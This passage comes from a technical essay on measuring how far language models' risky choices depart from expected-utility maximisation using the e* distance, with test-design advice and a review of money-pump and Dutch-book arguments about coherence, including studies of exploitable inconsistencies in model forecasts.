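An e* of 0.5 means little unless we know what a careless agent would score on the same budgets. In 1987 the economist Stephen Bronars proposed comparing people with simulated agents that pick a random point on each budget line, and researchers still do this. Echenique and colleagues simulated 10,000 datasets of random choices for each of their three surveys, although they note that complete randomness may not be the best comparison.

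When the two states are equally likely, any bundle with more of the expensive claim is dominated. If that claim costs r times as much as the other, these bundles make up a share 1/(1 + r) of the budget line, so a random agent chooses one with that probability. The table gives the chance that a random agent avoids them on every budget.

| Number of budgets | One claim costs twice as much | One claim costs four times as much |
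|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13% | 33% |
| 10 | 1.7% | 11% |
| 25 | 0.004% | 0.4% |

Ten moderate budgets are therefore enough to detect almost every random agent. Steep budgets detect fewer random agents but give a much higher e* to those they detect, so a mixture of slopes works best. Adding a third state makes the test stricter. When prices are nearly equal, the payoffs in a random bundle are in the right order, with smaller payoffs for more expensive claims, half the time with two states but only one time in six with three.

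Beating a random agent is a weak test for a current language model. The researcher should add simulated agents that choose at random but avoid dominated bundles, because these differ from an expected-utility maximiser only in subtler inconsistencies. It is also useful to simulate a maximiser whose beliefs vary by a known amount, which shows how large an e* that amount of error typically produces on these budgets. To compare the model with people, the researcher could give it the 25 budgets that every participant in the 2016 American survey faced.

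Some simple rules score perfectly, such as always buying equal numbers of both claims or putting everything on the claim with the lower risk-neutral price. The researcher should therefore report how strongly purchases respond to prices and whether one of these rules reproduces the model's answers.

More budgets give the test more power, but they also raise e*, because the score is the largest error that any choice requires. If a model makes a serious mistake in 2 per cent of its answers, the chance of at least one such mistake is 40 per cent in a dataset of 25 choices and 87 per cent in a dataset of 100. The longer test can therefore give a higher score even though the model is no less consistent. Two scores are comparable only if they come from the same number of budgets. Reporting e* with the worst one or two choices removed also helps, because a score that stays high without them points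 to a widespread problem.

### Finding out where the errors come from

The researcher can look for the cause of a high e* by changing one feature of the test at a time while keeping the budgets the same.

| Possible cause | What to change |
|---|---|
| Random sampling | Nothing: ask the identical question again |
| Arithmetic slips | Give the model a calculator, or list what sample allocations would pay |
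| Rounding | Compare whole numbers with decimals, or 100 tokens with 10,000 |
| Option order | List the two claims the other way round |
| Wording | Describe the same budget in different words, or state prices as payoffs per token |
| Role | Replace the investor with another decision-maker |
| Memory | Ask all the questions in one conversation, in a random order |

For order, wording and role, the most informative comparison is between datasets that use one version throughout and datasets that mix versions. For example, the researcher scores 25 answers to one wording, then 25 to another, then 25 with the wording chosen at random for each budget. If e* is low for each wording but high for the mixture, the wordings bring out different but internally consistent preferences. If e* is high for each wording alone, the main cause of the inconsistency is something other than the change in wording.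 All the datasets must contain the same number of choices, because a larger mixture would tend to have a higher e* even if wording had no effect.

Rounding needs particular care because e* is so sensitive to it. Suppose an agent wants equal payoffs in two equally likely states, has 100 tokens, and faces prices of 1 and 3.7. It should spend 21.28 tokens on the cheaper claim. If it rounds this to 21, it buys 21 of the cheaper claim and 21.35 of the more expensive one. This raises e* from 0 to 2.7, while EU efficiency stays at 0.99. People who choose with a mouse also have difficulty selecting exact amounts. In the surveys that Echenique and colleagues analysed, between 6 and 12 per cent of people kept all 25 choices within one unit of an equal split, and some of them had the highest e* in their survey.

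Allowing decimals reduces the rounding problem but does not remove it, because a model may still give round numbers. A further check is to relax the linear program by dropping its concavity constraint for any two payoffs whose order rounding could have reversed. Rounding cannot explain any error that remains.

The effect of option order depends on which distance the researcher computes. A model might treat whichever state comes first in the prompt as having a 55 per cent chance when both have 50. With known probabilities, its e* is at most 55/45 − 1 = 0.22. With subjective probabilities, a fixed order hides the bias, because it looks like a steady belief and the distance is 0. If the order varies from question to question, the same bias makes the beliefs inconsistent, and the subjective distance can reach (55/45)² − 1 = 0.49.

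*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* removes position bias from choices between two options by presenting them in both orders and taking half the difference between the two logit gaps. This cancels any constant bonus for the first position. Budget allocations have no equally safe correction, because averaging them across orders can create or hide inconsistencies. It is better to score each order separately and then score a mixture of the two.

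Memory of earlier answers can raise or lower the score. It may help a model apply one policy throughout, or lead it to repeat an early mistake. Asking each question in a separate conversation is the better default for measuring the model itself, but a company that plans to deploy an agent with a long memory should test it with that memory in place.

### Should a change of wording count?

Andrews holds that violations caused by rewording count as departures from expected-utility maximisation. The argument for this is strong. Expected utility depends only on payoffs and probabilities, so an agent that chooses differently when these stay the same is responding to something irrelevant under the theory. Users also phrase their questions in many ways, and someone who wanted to exploit the model could choose the wording.

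One reason to treat such differences as measurement error is that rewording a problem can change its meaning. If a prompt says that an asset "returns $0.42 per token", a reader may take this as the whole payoff or as a profit on top of the token. A model that read it the second way faced different prices from those in the dataset, and the researcher caused the error. Participants in the surveys saw one carefully designed screen, so a model that had to stay consistent across ten wordings would also be taking a harder test than they did. And because e* records the largest error, one badly written version can determine the score.

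These objections show that the researcher must first make sure that all versions of the question mean the same thing. One check is to ask the model, in a separate conversation, what a particular allocation would pay in each state. If it answers correctly for both wordings but still allocates its tokens differently, the inconsistency should count. If it misunderstands one version, the researcher should rewrite the question if a careful human reader could make the same mistake. Otherwise the misreading should count too, because misread prices are one of the errors that e* measures.

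Changing the role differs from changing the wording, because it can change whose money is at stake and whose attitude to risk matters. If a model chooses differently for an investor than for a treasurer, that should not count against it unless the two are supposed to have the same aims. Changing an irrelevant detail, such as the investor's name, is closer to a change of wording.

Which score to report first depends on the purpose of the test. A comparison with human data should start with the score for a single clear wording. A developer deciding whether to rely on a model's choices needs the mixed score, because a model that is consistent only within each wording could still give two users opposite advice about the same investment.

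### What to report

A model's settings can matter as much as the questions. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), which tested 20 models, is a good example of how to report them. It states whether each model always reasoned before answering, never did, or decided for itself. It also gives the output limits, 4,096 tokens for models without reasoning and 16,384 for those with it, and reports that no reasoning model ran out of tokens.

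Researchers should also report how they handled failed answers. Seror recorded a round as missing after three failed attempts. Leaving out missing rounds shrinks the dataset, which can only lower e* or leave it unchanged, so a model that fails to give valid answers on difficult budgets may look more consistent than it is.

A report on e* for a language model should include:

- the exact model version, the date, the temperature, the reasoning setting and the limit on output;
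- every prompt in full, with the role, the wordings and the order of the options;
- the states and their probabilities, and whether the model knew them;
- all prices and incomes, how the researcher drew them, and the highest e* they allow;
- the number of answers to each question, and whether the model could see its earlier answers;
- the number of invalid answers and retries, and the rule for handling them;
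- the median and spread of e*, the CCEI and EU efficiency for each set of budgets, and whether EU efficiency assumes risk aversion;
- e* without the worst one or two choices, and after allowing for rounding;
- the share of dominance violations, equal splits and all-or-nothing answers, and the response to prices;
- the scores of the simulated agents on the same budgets;
- separate and mixed scores for each change of order, wording or role;
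- the raw answers and the code.

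## Whether the distance measures coherence

Much of the interest in e* among AI researchers comes from coherence arguments. If those arguments are sound, very capable systems should score close to 0, and falling scores across model generations would suggest that models are becoming expected-utility maximisers. But a budget test can support that interpretation only if it tests the kind of coherence the arguments describe.

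A coherence argument usually has three steps:

1. An agent whose preferences fit no expected-utility function is liable to choose a course that is worse, by its own standards, than another open to it.
2. A sufficiently capable agent will not make such choices.
3. A sufficiently capable agent will therefore behave like an expected-utility maximiser.

The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage identify the preferences that fit expected utility, but they do not establish step 1, because they do not imply that an agent with other preferences will lose anything. Philosophers support step 1 with money pumps and Dutch books. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one but that together lose money whatever happens. According to the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, such arguments try to show that someone who breaks the rule in question can face a decision problem in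 which they act to their own guaranteed disadvantage, even though the bookie who exploits them knows no more than they do. The condition on the bookie matters because anyone can lose money to a better-informed opponent.

These arguments need assumptions about the agent, and the budget test treats each one differently.

| Assumption of the coherence argument | What the budget test does with it |
|---|---|
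| The agent has complete preferences | Presupposes it: every budget must get an answer, which then counts as a preference |
| Its preferences over outcomes stay fixed | Checks it in part: one utility function must fit all the choices in a dataset, but not choices made in other roles or at other times |
| It chooses in a particular way when trades come in sequence | Ignores it: each budget stands alone |
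| Outcomes are described so that behaviour could violate the axioms | Presupposes it: the experimenter decides that only the money paid in each state matters |

The last assumption concerns what counts as an outcome. An agent that pays to swap A for C, C for B and B for A seems foolish if the outcomes are the objects it ends up with. But if an outcome is a whole history, the agent may prefer the history in which it makes these trades. For any behaviour, some utility function ranks the resulting history highest, so no behaviour is incoherent under this description. The budget test avoids this problem by fixing the outcomes in advance as sums of money. It therefore treats anything else the model might care about, such as giving round numbers or appearing prudent to the user, as an error.

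e* does check whether preferences stay fixed, but only within a single dataset. Tak and colleagues changed a small model's attitude to risk by telling it to feel afraid or angry. If a researcher told the model to feel the same emotion throughout a dataset, e* would not detect the change.

### When the agent lacks a preference

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) offers money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, and something close to one for continuity. Completeness is the most important, because the pumps for the other axioms assume it. In *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, Gustafsson argues that the standard pump for transitivity fails if a rational agent may have incomplete preferences.

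That paper discusses someone who cannot rank a career in law against a career as a clarinettist. This person need not be indifferent between the two. Someone who was indifferent would choose law if it paid slightly more, but this person may still be unable to rank them, which philosophers call a preferential gap. The money pump for completeness relies on such a gap. Suppose the person swaps an offer from a law firm for a place in an orchestra, then swaps that place for the same law job at a slightly lower salary. Neither swap goes against a preference, but the person ends up with a worse offer than the one they started with.

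In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley replied that the agent need not make both swaps. It can adopt a policy of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. After leaving the better-paid law job for the orchestra, it would refuse the worse-paid law job. If the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows what trades are coming and it can reason backwards from later trades to earlier ones, this policy never requires it to act against its preferences. An agent that does not know what trades are coming may still end up worse off, but one can blame its ignorance instead of its preferences.

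*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) develops a formal version of this reply. The agent compares whole plans at the start, rules out any plan that another plan would improve on, and picks arbitrarily among the rest. Petersen proves that such an agent could not have done better by its own standards, given what it knew, however large the set of possible trades. Some of its preferential gaps survive even when unforeseen options appear later.

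John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objected that once this agent has picked a plan, it behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Petersen answered that a different menu can reveal the gap. Suppose an agent is offered A, B and A+, which is slightly better than A. It never takes A, but sometimes takes A+ and sometimes B. Indifference between A+ and B would explain this. But if the next menu is A+, B and B+, which is slightly better than B, an indifferent agent must take B+, whereas an agent with a gap may still take A+. If it does, no single complete ranking fits its choices from both menus.

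*Why Not Subagents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) made the stronger claim that an agent that avoids dominated strategies must maximise a utility function. It models an agent with gaps in its preferences as a committee whose members have different utility functions and can each veto a trade. Suppose the committee holds A and could swap it for B, and then B for A+. Some member ranks B below A and vetoes the first swap, so the committee never reaches A+. Thornley objected that only a short-sighted committee would fail in this way, since one that looked ahead would accept both swaps. A participant in the discussion of Petersen's paper replied that such an agent trades across its supposed gap whenever it gains by doing so, just as an agent with complete preferences would. Petersen's policy rules out staying with A, but it lets the agent finish with either A+ or B.

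Petersen seems to have the stronger argument about what preferences an agent can have without being exploited. Wentworth's point still matters for anyone who observes only one run of choices, such as a researcher with a budget dataset.

Forcing the agent to answer hides the missing preference. Suppose an agent judges bundles by their average payoff and their guaranteed payoff, and prefers one bundle to another only if it is better on one standard and no worse on the other. If the states are equally likely, prices are (1, 2) and the agent has 11 tokens, it prefers no affordable bundle to (9, 1). Any affordable bundle that guarantees at least 1 contains at most 10 claims in total, so none has a higher average. The same reasoning applies to (4, 2) at prices (1, 4) with 12 tokens. These are the two choices in dataset B, whose e* is 0.414.

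The agent judged the coin and the prices correctly and applied the same standards both times. With the same preferences, it could have scored 0 by spending half its tokens on each claim, buying (5.5, 2.75) and (6, 1.5). Its e* therefore depends on which acceptable bundles it happened to pick. Such an agent can get a positive score without having made a mistake, and a score of 0 does not show that its preferences are complete.

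Researchers could look for gaps in an agent's preferences by slightly improving one option and seeing whether its choice changes. *Comparative Incompleteness* (Karni and Vierø, 2022) proposes separate measures of incompleteness in beliefs and in tastes, and ways of eliciting them that give people a reason to answer truthfully. It illustrates the effects of incompleteness with a portfolio choice, so its approach fits well with budget tests. Gaps would be hard to tell from noise in a language model, because if a model answers close questions at random, its choices will often not respond to a small improvement either.

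### What it would take to exploit dataset B

Dataset B contains no cycle, so a trader who offered the agent only those two budgets could not exploit an inconsistency. The trader could buy a tails claim for two heads claims at the first prices and sell it for four at the second, but this profit comes from the change in prices and requires no mistake by the agent.

To exploit the agent, the trader has to offer the third budget, 13 tokens at the second prices, which exposed the inconsistency earlier. Suppose the agent spends the extra token on heads and buys (5, 2). The trader can buy that bundle for 9 tokens at the first prices and sell it to the agent for 13 at the second. The trader also buys (9, 1) for 13 tokens at the second prices and sells it to the agent for 11 at the first. The agent spends 24 tokens and the trader spends 22, so the trader's profit is 2 tokens, about 8 per cent of what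 the agent spends.

This works only if the agent buys a bundle like (5, 2), which its two earlier choices do not guarantee. With the non-concave utilities that the GRID method finds for dataset B, the agent would spend its 13 tokens on (9, 1), and the cycle would never appear. The trader also needs the agent's preferences to stay the same while prices change, and needs the agent to accept each trade without considering where the series leads. So 0.414 measures error only if we already know the agent is risk-averse, and even then the trader needs a further choice from the agent to make any money.

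Other agents have complete and transitive preferences that fit no expected-utility function. To exploit them, a trader may have to let them learn something between trades. *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (Elga and Gustafsson, 2026) describes such a scheme for agents that prefer known odds to unknown ones. Suppose an agent would rather bet on a coin landing heads than on the existence of alien life, and would rather bet on tails than against alien life. It is about to learn whether "heads" and "there is alien life" match, meaning that both are true or both are false.

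- If they match, a bet on alien life now pays the same as a bet on heads, and a bet against it pays the same as a bet on tails. The agent is indifferent within each pair.
- If they do not match, a bet on alien life pays the same as a bet on tails, and a bet against it pays the same as a bet on heads. The agent must like the tails bet at least as much as the heads bet, or the reverse.

Suppose that, on learning that they do not match, the agent likes the tails bet at least as much as the heads bet. Then, whatever it learns, it will be willing to swap its heads bet for the bet on alien life, although it prefers the heads bet now. If it instead likes the heads bet at least as much, the same happens with the tails bet and the bet against alien life. In both cases the agent can foresee that it will lose its present preference once it gets the news. A trader can offer to make the swap after the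 news, with a small bonus so that the agent will accept, and charge a fee now to withdraw the offer. The agent pays the fee to keep a bet that it could have kept for free by declining the swap.

Elga and Gustafsson's argument requires fewer assumptions than earlier ones of this kind, but the agent's preferences must still stay complete and transitive as it learns, its ranking of outcomes must not change, it must know what situation it is in, and it must disregard states that the evidence has ruled out. A test in which the agent divides each budget once and learns nothing before the payoff does not show how it would behave when it learns between choices.

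### Pressure to become a maximiser

Step 2 assumes that a capable agent will get rid of its inconsistencies. The philosopher Adam Bales argued in 2023 that we must weigh the disadvantages of maximising expected utility against those of being exploitable. Checking each decision against all the others takes time and computation. If an agent rarely meets anyone who knows its weaknesses and can arrange trades that exploit them, it may lose less by staying inconsistent.

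In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that maximising expected utility is neither necessary nor sufficient for rational agency. They think developers could build tool-like systems whose preferences are consistent within a task but don't fit any single utility function. The budget test looks at only one kind of task, so it could not distinguish such a system from one that maximises a single utility function across all tasks.

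Barrington's *Absolutist AI* (2023) describes an AI system that has absolute duties, such as never killing, and treats a small enough expected violation as zero. In one example, Ronnie aims a revolver at Amber, knowing that exactly one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the loaded chamber is next to fire, pulling the trigger would kill Amber, but not pulling it would lead to many other deaths. Otherwise, pulling the trigger would only frighten her. If Ronnie knew which chamber was loaded, it would be right not to pull the trigger in either case, because doing so would break the duty in the first and frighten Amber for no reason in the second. Without that knowledge, the risk of killing Amber is 1 per cent, and if that risk is small enough to ignore, Ronnie should pull the trigger for the chance of saving the others. These preferences violate Savage's sure-thing principle, so no expected-utility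 function fits them.

Barrington argues that such systems would face no pressure from their environment to become maximisers. That seems too strong, because Ronnie's preference will reverse no matter what Ronnie learns, the pattern that Elga and Gustafsson exploit. Ronnie would pay not to find out which chamber was loaded. The losses may still be worth accepting in exchange for a system that reliably refuses to kill. Either way, e* would not detect the departure from expected utility. If the system maximised its average payoff whenever no duty was at stake, it would score 0 on investment budgets, since no allocation of tokens risks killing anyone.

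Wentworth and David Lorell defended coherence arguments in 2024 with a deliberately simple theorem. An agent moves between states for a fixed number of steps, each action has a known result, and only the final state has any value. They show that some policies are optimal only if every final state is equally good. For example, suppose an agent can travel between any two cities at every step but always stays where it is. Staying in Oslo is optimal only if Oslo is at least as good as Lima, and staying in Lima is optimal only if the reverse is true. The same applies to every pair of cities, so the policy is optimal only for an agent that is indifferent between all of them.

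The theorem limits what the utility function may depend on, so it avoids the complaint that any behaviour maximises some utility function. Economists avoid the same problem in Afriat's theorem by requiring utility to rise with the payoffs. But the first theorem involves no uncertainty, so it does not support the independence axiom or weighting outcomes by probability. It also assumes that the agent cares only about where it ends up, which is one of the things critics of coherence arguments doubt.

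### A perfect maximiser that fails and simple rules that pass

Even when agents have complete and fixed preferences, e* can make a coherent agent look incoherent or an incoherent agent look coherent. The risk-seeking agent discussed earlier has a utility equal to the square of its payoff. If two states have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, claims on them cost 0.75 and 0.25 tokens, and the agent has one token, it maximises expected utility by buying (0, 4), which is no claims on the first state and four on the second.

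The agent's e* is 1/3, the worst score possible on this budget. Yet the agent satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so no money pump that exploits violations of those axioms works against it. If we don't assume risk aversion, its EU efficiency is a perfect 1.

If the states were equally likely, this agent would spend everything on the cheaper claim and have an e* of 0, so the error appears only when the states have unequal probabilities.

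Simple rules produce the opposite error. When two states are equally likely, an agent scores 0 if it always buys equal numbers of both claims, buys only the cheaper claim or spends half its tokens on each. A short spreadsheet formula could follow any of these rules. The score is defensible as a description of the choices, because coherence arguments conclude only that an agent will behave as if it maximised expected utility. But it gives no reason to expect that a model following such a rule has a stable goal that will guide its behaviour outside the test.

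The measure detects two of the rules when the odds are unequal. On the earlier budget with a 70 per cent chance of Red, e* is 1 for buying only the cheaper claim and for spending half on each, but still 0 for buying equal numbers of both.

### Measuring incoherence by guaranteed loss

Another way to grade incoherence is by how much the agent can be made to lose for certain. This loss has to be divided by the size of the bets, because anyone who can win $1 for certain can win $100 by making the bets 100 times larger. The statisticians Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane and the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld developed measures of this kind around the turn of the century, which differ in how they define the size of the bets.

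The choice of divisor matters. Suppose a forecaster gives rain and no rain a probability of 0.6 each, and will pay 60 cents for a $1 ticket on either. A bookie sells the forecaster both tickets for $1.20 and pays out $1 whatever the weather, so the forecaster loses 20 cents.

| Divisor | Amount | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| Face value of the two tickets | $2.00 | 0.10 |
| The most the forecaster could lose on each ticket, added up | $1.20 | 0.17 |
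| The most the bookie could lose on each ticket, added up | $0.80 | 0.25 |

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, divide the profit by face value. They show that the result is also a distance. Among all the ways to make the stated probabilities consistent, it is the smallest possible value of the largest correction to any one of them. In the example, changing both forecasts from 0.6 to 0.5 makes them consistent, a correction of 0.1 to each. The perturbation distance is also the smallest possible value of a largest correction, but it does not in general equal anyone's profit.

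The two can be linked in one special case. Suppose all the errors behind e* are errors in belief about a fair coin, and the agent sometimes overrates heads by the full factor of 1 + e and sometimes underrates it by the same factor. Its probability of heads then ranges from 1/(2 + e) to (1 + e)/(2 + e). A trader can buy a ticket that pays $1 on heads from the agent when its probability is low and sell it an identical ticket when its probability is high. The guaranteed profit is e/(2 + e) dollars, or half that per dollar of face value, counting both tickets. At GPT-4's median e* of 0.087 for its own decisions, the profit would be 2 cents per dollar of face value. At the Dutch median of 2.73, it would be 29 cents.

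If all the errors are in one direction, the trader cannot guarantee a profit. An agent that always gives a fair coin a two-thirds probability of heads and one third of tails is mistaken but consistent, so no Dutch book exists against it. Dataset A is like this, although its e* is 1. Errors in utilities also give no direct reason to expect a guaranteed profit. Agents with the same e* can therefore face a large guaranteed loss or none.

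Incoherence can also arise over time. Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, call a predictive model coherent if its current forecast equals the average of the forecasts it expects to make after seeing more data. Let D be the largest difference between these two in the probability they give to any event. Under the rules of betting that they set out, which limit how much the model can lose, the largest share of its starting wealth that an opponent can take for certain is

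D / (1 + D).

If a model now gives rain a 50 per cent chance but expects its later forecasts to average 70 per cent, D is 0.2 and an opponent can take one sixth of its wealth.

Reason and colleagues also tested whether incoherence harms decisions. They used eight approximate models, none of them a language model, and two rules for deciding what data to collect next. The rules always agree for a coherent model, but for these models they disagreed on 26 to 80 per cent of decisions. A second measure of incoherence, based on how far updates depart from the model's own expectations, indicated how much a model's evaluation of the options was distorted. It did not predict how much harm a disagreement would do, which depended on the accuracy of the model's predictions. They conclude that incoherence is a warning sign but does not prove that a model's decisions are bad.

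### Exploiting language models

In *Dutch Books and Money Pumps* (2025), Alina Chadwick, Anson Kahng and Jens Kipper showed that language models have inconsistencies an opponent could exploit. Andrews reports that they found models gave incoherent probabilities, which made Dutch books possible, and had intransitive preferences, which made money pumps possible. They also proposed correcting the models' outputs after the fact.

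Andrews and Sarkar measured the size of the problem for probabilities. They gave 15 models the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock and asked for the probabilities of 14 events about the next day's return, each in a separate conversation. They repeated this for 100 combinations of stock and date. In one case, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two ranges that do not overlap, but 0.8167 to the two ranges combined. A trader who bought a third of a ticket on each separate range and sold a third of a ticket on the combined range would make 1.1 cents per dollar of face value, whatever the stock did.

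The guaranteed profit ranged on average from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed much less in accuracy, although the more coherent ones also tended to be more accurate. GPT-OSS-120B became less coherent when questions linked two stocks or several days, and when the prompt included irrelevant remarks. The worst remarks raised the guaranteed profit about tenfold. Among the most harmful was a user's note that they knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of about 70 per cent.

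Random sampling explains little of this, since 95 per cent of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were the same in all five repetitions. When Andrews and Sarkar asked it all 14 questions at once, the incoherence almost disappeared. An opponent would therefore do best to spread the bets over separate conversations, so that the model cannot compare its answers. A human forecaster would remember the earlier bets and might refuse the last one. A model that is easy to exploit without memory could likewise become hard to exploit if it remembered its earlier bets.

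*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) reports milder incoherence in four small models (1.5 to 7 billion parameters). The researchers decided in advance to treat a median guaranteed profit below 0.05 as too small to matter, and every model fell below that threshold. But a model could be almost coherent in one format and incoherent across two phrasings of the same question. Averaging over topics can also hide a weakness that an opponent would look for. The largest model was close to perfect on capital cities, but the median profit against it was 0.43 to 0.48 on comparisons of mountain heights and river lengths.

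Evidence of preference cycles is also mixed. Song and colleagues found few clear violations of transitivity in Llama models choosing between gambles, so money pumps might be hard to find there. None of these results gives a value of e*. A model could do badly when asked to state probabilities but still divide budgets well, because the budget task can give it the probabilities.

### The case for and against e* as an index of coherence

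The best argument for e* is that it measures the behaviour that coherence arguments predict. Andrews notes that a test based on necessary and sufficient conditions is exhaustive, so an agent that passes cannot fail any further test of the same theory on the same data. A test of selected axioms can miss violations of the others.

The distance also detects bad choices that no trader can turn into a guaranteed profit. The dominance violation in dataset A creates no money pump, but the agent has chosen a course of action worse than another available to it, and step 1 of the coherence argument concerns choices of this kind. An agent can harm itself this way without an opponent, and such losses are probably more common than carefully arranged money pumps.

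The best argument against e* is that it can be higher for an agent that is harder to exploit. The cautious agent that slips from (10, 10) to (9.6, 10.1) has an e* of 3, although it loses little by the slip, which creates no money pump. In dataset C, a trader can take a fifth of what the agent spends, yet e* is only 1.

This objection rules out using e* to measure exploitability, but e* can still measure how closely a set of choices fits the theory. For that narrower purpose, the researcher needs some reason to think that the agent is risk-averse, because a perfect maximiser that isn't can get the worst possible score. The researcher also needs some reason to think that the agent has a preference between the bundles on offer, since otherwise the score may reflect arbitrary picks.

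A researcher who wants to know whether a model is exploitable should test that directly, and could do so by giving the model an endowment, offering it a series of trades built from its own earlier choices, and recording how much it has left at the end. Running the series once in a single conversation and once across separate ones would show whether the model avoids exploitation when it can see what it has already given up. Telling it the whole series in advance would test the foresight that Thornley's and Petersen's replies depend on.
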